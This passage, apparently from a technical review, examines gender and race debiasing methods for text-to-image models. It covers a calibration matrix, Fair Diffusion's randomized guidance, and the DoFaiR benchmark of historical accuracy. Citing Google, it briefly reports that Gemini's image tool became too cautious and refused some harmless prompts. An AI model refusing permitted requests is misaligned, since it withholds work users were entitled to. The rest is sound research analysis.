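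Chuang and colleagues mention history once, when discussing the method's failures. The matrix did little for racial diversity in images of mathematicians, although "mathematician" was one of the 80 training professions. They attribute this to the word's strong association with historical figures. They reasonably count that association as a bias to remove for "a photo of a mathematician", but it would be correct in a prompt about a particular mathematician of the past, and the matrix would shrink it by the same factor.

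## Fair Diffusion: steering each image toward a randomly chosen group, 2023

Fair Diffusion steers the image while the model is generating it and leaves the prompt's embedding unchanged. Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues introduced the method in *Fair Diffusion* in February 2023, the same month that Chuang and colleagues released the first version of their calibration matrix. For each image, the software picks a gender at random and pushes the image toward it. If half the pushes go each way and every push succeeds, half the images show women, however skewed the original model was.

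### The extra term in the noise estimate

The push uses semantic guidance, or SEGA, an image-editing technique from much the same team. Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *SEGA*, extended classifier-free guidance, which multiplies the change that the prompt makes to the noise estimate. With SEGA, a user can add short texts, here called concept prompts, such as "glasses" or "female person", and choose whether the image should move toward or away from each one. The noise estimate becomes

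ε̄ = ε(z, ∅) + s · [ε(z, c) − ε(z, ∅)] + γ

Everything before γ is ordinary classifier-free guidance. The last term, γ, is new, and the software computes it at each step:

1. Run the noise predictor on the current noisy grid z, with the concept prompt e in place of c.
2. Subtract the estimate without a prompt, which gives d = ε(z, e) − ε(z, ∅). To push away from the concept, reverse the sign of d.
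3. Rank the numbers in d by absolute size, and set those below a chosen percentile, the threshold λ, to zero.
4. Multiply the remaining numbers by the edit scale s_e. The result is γ.

With several concept prompts, the software computes a γ for each and adds them, weighted by concept if the user chooses.

The threshold limits how much of the image changes. Stable Diffusion's compressed image has 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 in all, so a threshold of 0.95 lets the edit change about 820 of them. Brack and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of the numbers were enough for most edits. When they added glasses to a portrait, the numbers that passed the threshold were mostly where the glasses appeared. Changing the style of a whole picture took about 10%.

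The edit scale sets how strongly the edit steers the image. Values of 3 or 4 are enough for subtle changes, and the scale can often go above 20 without visibly damaging the image. A warm-up setting switches γ off for the first few steps. Those steps determine most of the composition, so a longer warm-up preserves the layout and restricts the edit to details. An optional momentum setting adds a fraction of a running average of earlier values of γ, which speeds up changes that keep the same direction from step to step.

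Gender was an easy attribute to edit. Brack and colleagues generated 250 faces from the prompt "an image of the face of a random person", edited ten attributes one at a time, and had three annotators label each result. For gender, at least two annotators agreed on 239 of 241 edited images, and the edit had worked in all 239. The success rate for baldness was 82%.

That prompt left the person's gender open. In another example from the same study, the prompt is "a portrait of a king", and pushing away from "male" and toward "female" produces a queen. This is only one example, but it shows that the push can override a gender the prompt implies. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues had exempted words such as "king" from their projection to preserve this gender information.

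### The random draw

Fair Diffusion uses two concept prompts, "female person" and "male person". Before generating each image, the software picks one of the two at random, with equal odds, and pushes the image toward that prompt and away from the other.

*Repository to the Paper Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) includes a code example with the prompt "a photo of the face of a firefighter". It uses a guidance scale of 7, an edit scale of 4, a threshold of 0.95 and a warm-up of 10 steps. In a run of 50 steps, the steering would begin a fifth of the way through, before the point at which *LightFair* found male and female doctors still almost indistinguishable.

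Suppose that, for one number in the grid, the noise predictor estimates 0.20 without a prompt, 0.30 for the firefighter prompt, 0.25 for "female person" and 0.15 for "male person". Leaving out momentum, the calculation is:

- Ordinary guidance gives 0.20 + 7 × 0.10 = 0.90.
- If the draw selects a woman, moving toward "female person" adds 4 × 0.05 = 0.20, and moving away from "male person" adds another 0.20. The estimate becomes 1.30.
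- If the draw selects a man, both contributions change sign and the estimate becomes 0.50.
- If both differences are below the threshold, the number stays at 0.90 in either case.

The calculation of the push does not use the word "firefighter", although the word affects the half-finished image on which the predictor works. Friedrich and colleagues present this independence from the prompt as an advantage. Inserting "female" into a prompt requires software that can parse the sentence well enough to find the right place for the word, which their method does not need.

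Fair Diffusion also compares SEGA with prompt rewriting on a few images of firefighters. Rewriting the prompt as "a female firefighter" often changed the background and clothing, and sometimes failed to change the person's gender. SEGA changed the gender and kept most of the picture the same. It takes more computation, since two concept prompts require four noise estimates per step instead of two.

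The odds of the draw set the target distribution. With odds of 70 to 30 in favour of "female person", about 70% of the images should show women. More precisely, let p be the probability of a push toward "female person", a the share of those pushes that produce a woman, and b the share of pushes toward "male person" that produce a man. The expected share of women is

p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

If every push works, a and b are both 1 and the share is p. The model's original skew then has no effect, so nobody has to measure it first, which is an advantage over the calibration matrix. But the skew returns to the extent that pushes fail. For example, if some pushes toward female firefighters fail, so that a is only 0.8 while b is still 1, even odds give 40% women and odds of 70 to 30 give 56%.

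### The audit and the results

Friedrich and colleagues first audited the components of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They searched LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the model, for pictures that CLIP matched to "A photo of the face of a…" followed by one of more than 150 occupations. They then used the FairFace classifier to label the apparent gender of the people in the 1.83 million images they found.

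Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024) audited 150 occupations in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, the journal version of the study. In the training images, 64 occupations leaned female and 86 leaned male. Only about 5%, including "teacher", had almost no gender skew. In the same audit, they found that generated images are often more skewed than the training images.

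Friedrich and colleagues also tested CLIP itself by checking whether its embeddings of pictures of particular subjects were closer to those of men than to those of women. Men were closer to science than to the arts, and closer to engineering than to caregiving, with effect sizes of 0.63 and 0.57 standard deviations. The effects were much larger when comparing White men with Black women, but that test used only three pictures of each group. CLIP's bias also complicates the main audit because CLIP chose the images. The researchers set a low similarity threshold to avoid missing too many people of the less typical gender for each occupation.

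To test the steering, the researchers generated 250 images per occupation with the original model, then again from the same starting noise with the random push added. They counted an occupation as fair if women made up 46% to 54% of the images. Fair Diffusion brought the share into this band for all six occupations they show individually, including firefighter, designer and coach. For the full list, they calculated one median for the female-leaning occupations and another for the male-leaning ones. Both medians were outside the band with the original model and inside it with Fair Diffusion.

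Although the medians fall inside the band, most occupations may not, and Friedrich and colleagues report considerable remaining variation. Some of it is chance, since with 250 independent draws at even odds, nearly one occupation in five would fall outside the band even if every edit worked. Some of it comes from edits that failed. The researchers note that stronger edit settings would enforce the chosen gender more reliably but change more of the image, so they kept the settings fairly low.

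Fair Diffusion clearly failed on "dishwasher," a word for both a job and a machine. A search of LAION-5B for "a photo of the face of a dishwasher" mostly returned machines. Stable Diffusion also mostly generated machines, so the method had few faces to steer.

The wording of the concept prompts also mattered. Friedrich and colleagues tried four alternatives to the opposed pair, and none brought both medians into the band:

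| Push toward | Push away from | Suggested reason for the weaker result |
|---|---|---|
| "female person" | nothing | a push in one direction helps, but less than two |
| "female person" | "male person, female person" | the two pushes partly work against each other |
| "female gender" | "gender" | the model has a poor grasp of "gender" |
| "female person" | "female person, male person, non-binary person" | overlapping concepts, and a poor grasp of "non-binary" |

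For men, each alternative uses the corresponding male terms. The method depends on what the model has learned about a group. This is a particular problem for non-binary people, for whom the instructions gave unreliable results. With another pair of concepts, "homosexual" often produced male couples, and producing female couples required the word "lesbian".

The journal version extends the method to age. It divides people into three groups, under 20, 20 to 39, and 40 or over, and gives each a one-in-three chance of being chosen. The method then steers the image toward the chosen group and away from the other two. Without steering, Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced mostly people aged 20 to 39. Steering brought each group's average share to within four percentage points of a third. Gender steering also reduced skew in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and in two models with different designs, DeepFloyd IF and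 Paella. For race, the study provides only example images.

Nearly all these measurements rely on the FairFace classifier. When Brack and colleagues evaluated SEGA, they tried a different classifier that was over 95% accurate on photographs of celebrities. Its accuracy on generated faces fell below 20% for some attributes, so they used human annotators instead. FairFace may well do better on gender, which is easier to recognise than most facial attributes, but a human check of the Fair Diffusion images would have made the results more convincing.

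### The lookup table

For use outside the laboratory, Friedrich and colleagues propose a lookup table of concepts with known biases and the instructions for each. When someone enters a prompt about a firefighter, the software recognises the concept, finds the matching pair of concept prompts and applies the push. A prompt that matches nothing in the table goes through unchanged, as "the Pope" would if nobody had listed it.

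The experiments did not test this gate. Friedrich and colleagues state that they applied the guidance to every image, regardless of what the model produced without it or what biases the training data contained. Teachers, already close to balanced in the training images, got the same guidance as firefighters. That does little harm when every prompt names an occupation and the target is an even split, because a balanced occupation should stay balanced. But the experiments included no prompts for which the guidance should have been off, so the results show how well the guidance works but not whether a table would select the right prompts.

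A table that simply matched the word "firefighter" would also match "a male firefighter" and push half of those images toward women. It would match "a firefighter in Victorian London" too. Avoiding these mistakes would require interpreting the rest of the prompt, a kind of language understanding that the method otherwise doesn't need. Friedrich and colleagues describe automatic detection of unfairness as a future goal, and suggest that people could fill in the table beforehand when they already know which concepts are biased.

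### Letting the user choose the proportions

Friedrich and colleagues evaluated their method against an even split, but they don't argue that an even split is always right. They regard fairness as subjective, with no universal definition. Building each definition into the training data would require a separate dataset and model, whereas Fair Diffusion only needs different odds of choosing each group. They also want to return some control over generated images to users, because a few organisations with large computing resources currently hold most of it.

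Someone who wants pictures to reflect the present workforce could base the odds on their country's employment statistics. An advertiser might temporarily over-represent a group to draw attention to discrimination, or change the proportions gradually so that people get used to them. Friedrich and colleagues consider all these uses legitimate and decline to recommend a particular distribution.

Their argument is strongest for someone who generates many pictures and controls the settings, such as a designer producing a set of stock images. It is weaker for someone who asks a commercial service for one picture of a nurse, because that person gets a single random draw and the proportions only become visible across many requests. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the lookup table would let the method run automatically inside such a service, but if the company fills in the table, the company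 chooses the proportions. A user could still protect a historical prompt by turning the guidance off, if the service allows it.

Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge that malicious users could use their control over the model to strengthen its stereotypes or make its images less diverse, and they call for ways to detect such misuse. It requires no more technical skill than the intended use, since someone who can set the odds to 50% women can also set them to zero.

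## Why these methods treat every prompt alike

The calibration matrix changes the prompt's embedding and Fair Diffusion changes the noise estimate, but both apply the same rule to "a doctor" and "the Pope". Four features of the 2023 work may explain this, though some of these explanations hold up better than others. Neither correction uses any information about why a prompt leans toward one gender. The matrix comes from pairs of prompts in which gender should always disappear. Both methods aim for parity on every prompt. Both teams tested their methods on occupations, where parity is a sensible goal.

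### The same lean for different reasons

If captions about doctors mostly accompany pictures of men, CLIP's training moves the embedding of "a doctor" toward the embeddings of images of men. It does the same to "a male doctor" because of what "male" means, and to "the Pope" because every pope has been a man. All three embeddings end up closer to images of men, with no label to show why.

The table illustrates the consequence with invented numbers. Each number is a prompt's position along the gender direction, where 0 is neutral and positive values are on the male side. The correction multiplies every position by a shrink factor of 1/4. The Founding Fathers were the men who led the American Revolution and framed the US Constitution.

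| Prompt | Before | After | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a doctor" | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| "a male doctor" | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| "the Founding Fathers" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Only "a doctor" needed correcting, and it changed the least. Multiplication reduces the largest leans the most, and in this example those are the correct ones. "The Founding Fathers" ends up at 0.10, the value "a doctor" started with. If this number alone determined the gender of the people pictured, the model would now draw women among the Founding Fathers as often as it used to draw female doctors. The image network also uses the rest of the embedding, so the real effect could be smaller.

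Fair Diffusion uses even less information about the prompt, because it computes its push from the phrases "female person" and "male person". Its threshold never switches the push off, because the threshold is a percentile and the largest differences always pass, even if all of them are tiny.

The model does contain information about whether a prompt already states a gender. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the outputs of the cross-attention layers align with a "male" direction at the first denoising step. In the middle layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the alignment was much stronger for prompts such as "A photo of a male doctor" than for those such as "A photo of a doctor". The same pattern appeared in three other models. In the invented example, too, a cut-off at 0.3 would separate "a doctor" from the other two prompts. The 2023 methods have no such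 cut-off. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that a fixed steering strength stays the same whether or not a prompt already states an attribute. It may be too weak to correct the neutral prompts, or so strong that it overrides a stated gender.

But the size of a prompt's lean toward one gender is only a clue to its cause. In tests by Chuang and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced no women for "carpenter", a result that would be correct for "the Pope". A rule based only on the size of the lean, or on the model's usual output, might class the two prompts together. Distinguishing them requires knowing that some carpenters are women and no pope has been. A linear operator that shrinks every embedding by the same factors cannot use that fact, even if traces of it exist elsewhere in the embedding.

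### Pairs that should become identical

Chuang and colleagues fitted their matrix with a loss that penalizes any remaining difference between "a photo of a male baker" and "a photo of a female baker". The loss has no term that rewards preserving a gender the user asked for.

Adding such a reward would not solve the problem, because the prompts that state a gender are the same ones that the loss tries to merge. Suppose a new term, with weight μ, penalized the loss of the difference between the two bakers, while the existing term, with weight λ′, penalized whatever difference was left. Ignoring the term that keeps embeddings near their starting point, the best shrink factor p along their gender direction minimizes

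λ′p² + μ(1 − p)²

which gives p = μ/(λ′ + μ). With equal weights, the factor is 1/2. The matrix would then keep half of the stated gender and also half of the unwanted lean in "a baker".

Chuang and colleagues measured how close the paired prompts came to each other. They averaged the distance between the two embeddings in a pair before and after applying the matrix:

| Pairs | Before | After | Share left |
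|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, training professions | 0.56 | 0.14 | 25% |
| Gender, test professions | 0.54 | 0.16 | 30% |
| Race, training professions | 0.70 | 0.23 | 33% |
| Race, test professions | 0.69 | 0.26 | 38% |

They present these results as evidence that the matrix works on professions it was not built from, and the small gap between training and test professions supports that. But the results also show that the matrix erased 70% to 75% of the difference between prompts that ask for a man and prompts that ask for a woman, which is what the loss was designed to do.

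These averages may understate the shrinkage. If all 80 pairs differed by the same vector of length 0.56, the experiment's setting of λ = 500 would leave less than 1% of the difference. The matrix left 25%, so the pairs probably differ in more than one direction. Most likely, the matrix almost removed the direction common to all professions, and most of the remaining difference is specific to individual professions. It is unclear whether the image network can use that remainder to tell a male baker from a female one.

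Distances between embeddings also predict the generated images poorly. On the test professions, the distance within gender pairs fell by 70%, but the gender discrepancy in the images fell by only 14%. We therefore can't conclude from the table that 70% of "male doctor" images will show the wrong gender.

Fitting the correction differently can preserve a gender stated in the prompt. Hirota and colleagues trained a small network to adjust CLIP's text embeddings, using 170,624 image captions that mention people. In a caption such as "A woman is eating salad", they replaced "woman" with "person" and trained the network to place this neutral version equally far from the "woman" and "man" versions. They also penalized changes to the embedding of the original caption, so the training included many examples in which gender should stay.

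The finished network, which took five hours to train on one graphics processor, applies the same rule to every prompt without checking whether it specifies a gender. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, it still kept the requested gender in 100% of images, and it lowered the discrepancy on neutral prompts from 0.51 to 0.39. The training examples may not fully explain these results, because the network is also nonlinear, but the results show that a uniform rule need not damage prompts such as "a male doctor".

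Hirota and colleagues found gendered captions using a word list that includes "queen", "prince" and "emperor" but not "king" or "pope". Training on captions chosen this way would not teach the network that "the Pope" in a historical prompt implies a gender.

### Parity as the goal for any subject

Both 2023 teams measured success against equal shares, whatever the subject of the prompt. Suppose someone asks for four pictures, each showing one holder of an office that only men have held. With the random draw, and if the guidance always succeeds, each picture has a 1/2 chance of showing a man, so the chance that all four do is (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. On average, two of the four pictures are wrong. For ten pictures, the chance of getting only men is about one in a thousand.

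Fair Diffusion can treat prompts differently, since anyone who knows that a prompt is about the papacy can set the chance of generating a man to 100%. Parity is only the default, but someone has to notice when it is wrong for a prompt. The projection matrix has no such setting, which matters if, as Shen and colleagues argue, absolute equality is not always the right goal.

Later work shows that a method can adapt to each prompt and still aim for parity regardless of the subject. In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticize earlier corrections of CLIP as "one-size-fits-all" because they apply the same transformation to every input. They suspect that the gender direction separating "a picture of a male nurse" from "a picture of a female nurse" differs from the one separating a baby boy from a baby girl. Their method therefore uses a language model to write male and female versions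 of each query, then computes a gender direction from them. It then adjusts the query's embedding until it is equally close, on average, to relevant images of each gender.

For "nurse", this means the query should be as close to pictures of male nurses as to pictures of female nurses. The definition can't be applied to "pope", since there are no pictures of female popes to average over. The procedure would probably run anyway, because it takes the 100 images of women most similar to the query, whatever they show, and treats them as relevant. It would then make "pope" equally similar to pictures of men and to pictures of women who resemble popes in some respect.

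Gerych and colleagues explicitly assume that a query does not name the attribute. They suggest leaving queries that do name it unchanged, and consider such queries straightforward to detect with a language model or a list of gendered words. A word list would catch "a male nurse" but miss "the Pope" unless somebody had added the word. To catch "the Pope", a language model would have to check for more than explicit mentions of gender.

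### Tests that reward parity alone

The discrepancy score used by Chuang and colleagues depends only on how evenly the images divide between groups. A model that ignored every gender word and drew men and women equally often would get a perfect score of 0 on every profession. If someone applied the same score to "a male doctor", a model that correctly drew only men would get 0.707, the worst possible score for two groups.

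Neither of the 2023 teams reported a score for prompts that state a gender. Hirota and colleagues later tested such prompts with the hard projection in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They inserted "female" or "male" before each occupation, generated 100 images per prompt, and counted how many showed the requested gender. The original model was right every time. With the projection, accuracy fell to 58% for women and 79% for men. The share of images showing women was therefore 58% when the prompt said "female" and 21% when it said "male", a difference of 37 percentage points, compared with 100 in the original model. Accuracy may have fallen further for women because the image network's own skew toward men has more influence once the projection has weakened the stated gender.

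If Hirota and colleagues had tested only neutral prompts, the projection would have looked like a small improvement. Their result does not give an error rate for the calibration matrix or Fair Diffusion.

Restricting a test to neutral prompts can be reasonable. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) looks for neutral wordings that still produce skewed images, including in already debiased models. Before generating the test images, it discards prompts that reveal the attribute being tested, whether directly or through a pronoun or a gendered name, because otherwise it would count following the prompt as bias. But the test then can't distinguish a model that follows the word "male" in a prompt from one that ignores it.

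A separate check doesn't need many images. *LightFair* generated 20 images for each of its prompts that stated a gender, such as "Photo portrait of a male doctor, a person", and reports none of the wrong gender. With 20 correct images, the true error rate for a prompt could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence), but a failure as large as the projection's would have been obvious.

Testing only on neutral prompts removes much of the incentive to build a method that treats prompts differently, though it doesn't itself make a method uniform. A gate that switches the correction on or off for each prompt cannot improve a parity score computed only on neutral prompts, and the score may get worse each time the gate mistakenly switches the correction off for one of them.

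### The lookup table against the universal matrix

Treating every prompt alike has practical advantages. The matrix requires no training or labelled images, and applying it takes very little compute. Nobody has to parse the prompt or decide which subjects need correction.

A correction applied to every prompt can also cover subjects that its designers never considered. Chuang and colleagues' main criticism of Fair Diffusion's lookup table is that it misses such subjects. If nobody has listed "beekeeper", a prompt about a beekeeper gets no correction. Shen and colleagues agree that the lookup approach is ineffective for occupations that nobody identified in advance. This criticism of its coverage seems right, since people can ask for far more subjects than anyone will enter by hand.

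The two methods differ less than they seem to, because the matrix also starts from a list, the 100 job titles that GPT-4 supplied. A language model could just as easily fill a lookup table with many more entries. The evidence that the matrix generalizes is also much stronger for embeddings than for images. The image results of the two methods are not directly comparable, because the teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion and different classifiers.

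Anyone can also read the table, see which concepts it changes, and correct an entry. Friedrich and colleagues allow different instructions for different concepts, so the instructions for "firefighter" and "nurse" could differ in strength or target proportions. The matrix combines all its professions into one set of shrink factors that are hard to inspect.

Most importantly for historical prompts, the two methods make different mistakes. When the table lacks an entry, the model's original skew remains, which is wrong for "beekeeper" but right for "the Pope". When the matrix is applied to a prompt it was not designed for, it weakens a gender component that may have been correct. Someone producing stock photographs may reasonably worry more about missing a biased occupation, while an unwanted correction is worse for someone illustrating a history lesson. Neither 2023 paper estimates how often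 users write each kind of prompt, so their results can't show which mistake would be more common in practice.

As a compromise, the table could list exceptions instead, and the software would apply the matrix to every other prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar in 2016 when they exempted gendered words from their projection. The same objection about coverage would apply, because the list could miss historical subjects that nobody had thought of.

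### One rule, different results

These methods are uniform in their rules, though this is less true of Fair Diffusion as proposed than as tested. The proposed system uses a lookup table as a crude filter for which prompts to act on, but Friedrich and colleagues tested the procedure without it.

The same rule can also affect prompts very differently. The matrix shrinks only the part of an embedding that lies along its bias directions, so it should barely change "a photo of a mountain" if that embedding has almost no gender component. With Fair Diffusion, the prompt still guides the image during the random push, so the push may fail if the prompt has a very strong gender association. If half of the pushes toward women failed, each picture in the earlier example would have a 3/4 chance of showing a man. These failures would make the historical pictures more accurate by raising the chance of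 four men from 1/16 to about 5/16.

The same method can reduce skew in one case and increase it in another. Gerych and colleagues searched a collection of face photographs with negative stereotype words such as "delinquent", and measured how far the gender mix of the results departed from that of the whole collection (0 means no departure). With a larger CLIP model, the calibrated projection of Chuang and colleagues reduced the departure from 0.094 to 0.041. With a smaller CLIP model and the same photographs, the projection increased the departure from 0.133 to 0.426. In a separate test with queries about hair colour, correcting for gender made the racial mix more skewed, raising the corresponding measure from 0.606 to 0.877.

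## Historical prompts and the cost in accuracy, 2024

In February 2024, soon after Google added pictures of people to its Gemini chatbot, users found that it responded to historical prompts with racially diverse Nazis, Vikings and US Founding Fathers. Google suspended the feature on 22 February, according to Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race*.

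Later that year, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced DoFaiR (short for "demographic factuality representation"), a benchmark for this kind of error, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They tested written instructions to draw diverse people, not projection or guidance, so their results are only indirect evidence about those two methods.

### What Google said about Gemini

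Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the suspension the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that someone who asks for football players, or for a person walking a dog, may want to see a range of people, but that someone who asks for "a Black teacher in a classroom", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. His examples cover much the same three kinds of prompt as "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "the Pope", so Google did not intend to treat every prompt alike.

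He said the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". He also said the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

Raghavan didn't explain what the tuning consisted of. It could have been extra training of Imagen 2, the image model behind the feature, or a change to the instructions that the chatbot passed to the model. Press accounts suggest it was the instructions. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the images more diverse, and Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) gives the same explanation in its headline. Google's post doesn't confirm this, but it doesn't suggest embedding projection or sampling guidance either.

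SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Google planned to restore pictures of people in August 2024 along with a new model, Imagen 3. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a language model that adds detail to prompts for some versions of Imagen 3 and 4 unless the customer turns it off. Google has therefore used prompt rewriting in later products, but this is not evidence of whether Gemini did so in February 2024.

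### How DoFaiR establishes the facts

DoFaiR has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each names a historical event and a group of participants. It also records which races or genders took part (the "involved" groups) and which made up the largest share (the "dominant" group or groups). Wan and colleagues built the entries mostly with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model:

1. GPT-4o proposed famous events for different periods since 1700, six world regions and different majority groups, along with three groups of participants for each event.
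2. GPT-4o wrote search queries about the participants' race or gender, and the software collected matching passages from Wikipedia.
3. GPT-4o read the passages and listed the dominant and involved groups, citing its evidence. The researchers dropped entries without any.
4. The researchers sampled 100 race entries and 26 gender entries from each region. They also removed gender entries whose wording gave the answer away by calling the participants female.

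Two student volunteers then checked 100 race entries and 30 gender entries, and judged about 93% of the labels correct. They mainly compared the labels with the passages GPT-4o had cited, and searched further only when these weren't enough. The check therefore shows that GPT-4o's labels matched its sources fairly well, but it is weaker evidence that the sources gave a complete account of who took part.

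Many of the entries are less clear-cut than "the Pope". By the counts in the appendix, the average race entry lists 2.3 of the seven racial groups, and women took part in 114 of the 156 gender entries. A mixed picture can be accurate for such events. (The same counts have men taking part in 158 of the 156 entries, so they contain at least a small mistake.)

### Scoring an image

For each entry, Wan and colleagues prompted the image model to show the faces of representative participants. The FairFace classifier then assigned each face it detected one of two genders and one of seven races: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino.

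Suppose the participants in an event were all White, and the image shows six White faces, one Black face and one East Asian face. DoFaiR has four scores:

| Score | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant accuracy | share of the seven groups correctly classed as dominant or not | 7/7 = 100% |
| Involved accuracy | share of the seven groups correctly shown or correctly left out | 5/7 = 71% |
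| Involved F-1 | balance of false inclusions and omissions, calculated for the groups present and those absent, then combined | 0.50 for presence, 0.80 for absence |
| Diversity divergence | number of groups shown minus the true number, divided by seven | (3 − 1)/7 = 29% |

Diversity divergence should be near zero, and the other scores should be high. Divergence can be negative if an image shows too few groups, so an average near zero may combine images with too many groups and images with too few.

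If an event had one dominant race and the image shows a different one, the image still scores 71% on dominant accuracy, because five of the seven groups are correctly classed as not dominant. An average in the seventies can therefore include many images with the wrong dominant race.

### The cost of asking for diversity

Wan and colleagues tested OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, both of which newer models have since replaced. They first ran the prompts unchanged, then added one of two instructions from earlier research. One was to show people "from diverse racial groups". The other was to draw the scene as if anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The gender versions use similar wording.

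Both instructions lowered involved accuracy for race in both models:

| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.90% | 63.70% |
| "Diverse" instruction | 56.63% | 58.56% |
| "Irrespective" instruction | 56.39% | 60.79% |

Because there are seven groups, DALL-E 3's drop of a little over 8 points means the average image wrongly shows or omits 0.6 more groups. Its dominant accuracy for race also fell, from 77% to 72% with either instruction.

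The prompts included the phrase "from diverse racial groups," so the models were arguably just following instructions. The test therefore makes more sense as a simulation of a service that adds the phrase without telling the user, as Gemini reportedly did.

The instructions did not always reduce accuracy. Averaged over the two instructions, DALL-E 3 showed more racial groups than before in 54.7% of cases. Involved accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases (about 35% of all cases) and stayed the same or rose in the rest, which is possible because many of the real events involved several races. Gender diversity rose in 38.6% of all cases, and it rose while accuracy fell in 26.3% of all cases.

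### The headline figures

Wan and colleagues summarize the effect as a 181.66% increase in diversity divergence and an 11.03% decrease in accuracy. Both figures are relative changes, so accuracy did not fall by 11 percentage points.

The first figure can be reproduced from DALL-E 3's results alone. With the "diverse" and "irrespective" instructions, its divergence rose by 50% and 63% for race, and by 309% and 305% for gender. The average of these four increases is 181.66%.

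The percentage increases for gender are large mainly because the starting value was small. Without an instruction, DALL-E 3's gender divergence was 5.22%, or about 0.1 extra genders per image. With either instruction, it was about 21%, or 0.4 extra. For race, the average rose from 1.3 extra groups per image to 2.0 or 2.2, depending on the instruction. These increases are real, but "181.66%" makes them sound larger than they are.

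The published 11.03% fall in accuracy is harder to reproduce. Applying the same averaging to DALL-E 3's involved accuracy gives a relative fall of 11.35%, or about 8 percentage points. The published figure matches only one of the four falls, for gender with the "irrespective" instruction, where accuracy dropped from 78.36% to 69.72%. The discrepancy may be a mistake, but it makes little difference to the conclusion.

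At least one row of the gender results also looks like a copying error. With the "diverse" instruction, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical values on all four scores (81.12%, 71.68%, 62.70% and 21.33%). Two different models are very unlikely to match on all four to two decimal places.

The headline average increase in divergence includes the suspect row for DALL-E 3. Replacing that row's value with the one for the "irrespective" instruction changes the average only slightly, to 180.7%. The race results don't use this row.

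For Stable Diffusion, the instructions had little visible effect on gender accuracy. With the "irrespective" instruction, whose row is not in doubt, involved accuracy fell only from 71.79% to 70.65%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance with 156 entries.

### Errors without any instruction

DALL-E 3 made most of its racial errors even without diversity instructions. Its involved accuracy without them was 64.90%, meaning it got about 2.5 of the seven racial groups wrong in the average image, and the instructions raised this to about 3. Removing the instructions would therefore not have made the images historically accurate.

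Some of these errors probably come from the measurement. In a picture of a crowd, a single misread face adds a race that isn't there. If FairFace were wrong about one face in ten, and its mistakes were independent, a picture with eight faces would have a 57% chance of containing at least one misread face. Girrbach and colleagues found that even people often disagree about whether a face is White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and DoFaiR treats these as separate groups. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may respond to irrelevant features.

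Involved accuracy also rewards a model for showing few groups. On average, 4.7 of the seven groups were absent from the real event, and leaving them out counts as correct. Based on the counts in the appendix, a program that drew only White people for every event would score about 72% for race. That is higher than DALL-E 3 scored in any of the tests, even though the program would be badly wrong about most of African and Asian history. Comparing the same model with and without an instruction is still informative, but the score is a poor measure of a model's overall historical accuracy.

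### Adding facts to the prompt

Wan and colleagues then tried to repair DALL-E 3's prompts while keeping the diversity instruction. They first had a language model reason "step by step" about the picture before DALL-E 3 generated it. This restored involved accuracy for race nearly to the level without an instruction, but did not help much with gender. In some cases the language model's output correctly stated that only men had taken part in an event, but still included a plan to add women to follow the diversity instruction.

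The proposed remedy, fact-augmented intervention, prompts the language model with a more specific question about the group's racial or gender composition in history. The language model turns its answer into an instruction, which the software appends to the image model's prompt. One version relies on what the language model learned in training, while the other first retrieves relevant passages from Wikipedia.

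For race, DALL-E 3's involved accuracy was:

| Addition to the prompt | With "diverse" instruction | With "irrespective" instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 56.63% | 56.39% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.81% | 62.92% |
| Facts from the language model | 66.09% | 60.89% |
| Facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 69.46% |

Retrieved facts raised accuracy above the 64.90% that DALL-E 3 reached with no diversity instruction, so they also corrected some of the model's own errors. For gender, they only brought accuracy back to about its original level, with scores of 77.50% and 79.25% compared with 78.36% without the instruction.

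This test considerably favored the remedy because the retrieved facts were close to an answer key. Wan and colleagues retrieved them from the same source, and with the same kind of queries, that they had used to build the labels. GPT-4o wrote both the labels and the summaries of the facts. If it misread a Wikipedia passage the same way both times, an image that repeated the mistake would count as accurate. A fairer test would check the images against labels from historians or other independent sources.

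The experiment also included no neutral prompts, such as "a doctor", so it is unclear how the remedy would handle present-day doctors. Wan and colleagues report that it preserves diversity, but they measured diversity only against the composition of historical groups. If the language model retrieved the share of men in the profession and instructed the image model to match it, the images could be accurate but far from parity.

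The researchers could not test the remedy on Stable Diffusion because the long prompts produced distorted faces and unnatural colours, and FairFace had difficulty detecting faces in the images. They suspect that the model handles long text poorly. The text encoder's limit of 77 tokens may have contributed by cutting off some of the added facts.

### Whether the results apply to projection and guidance

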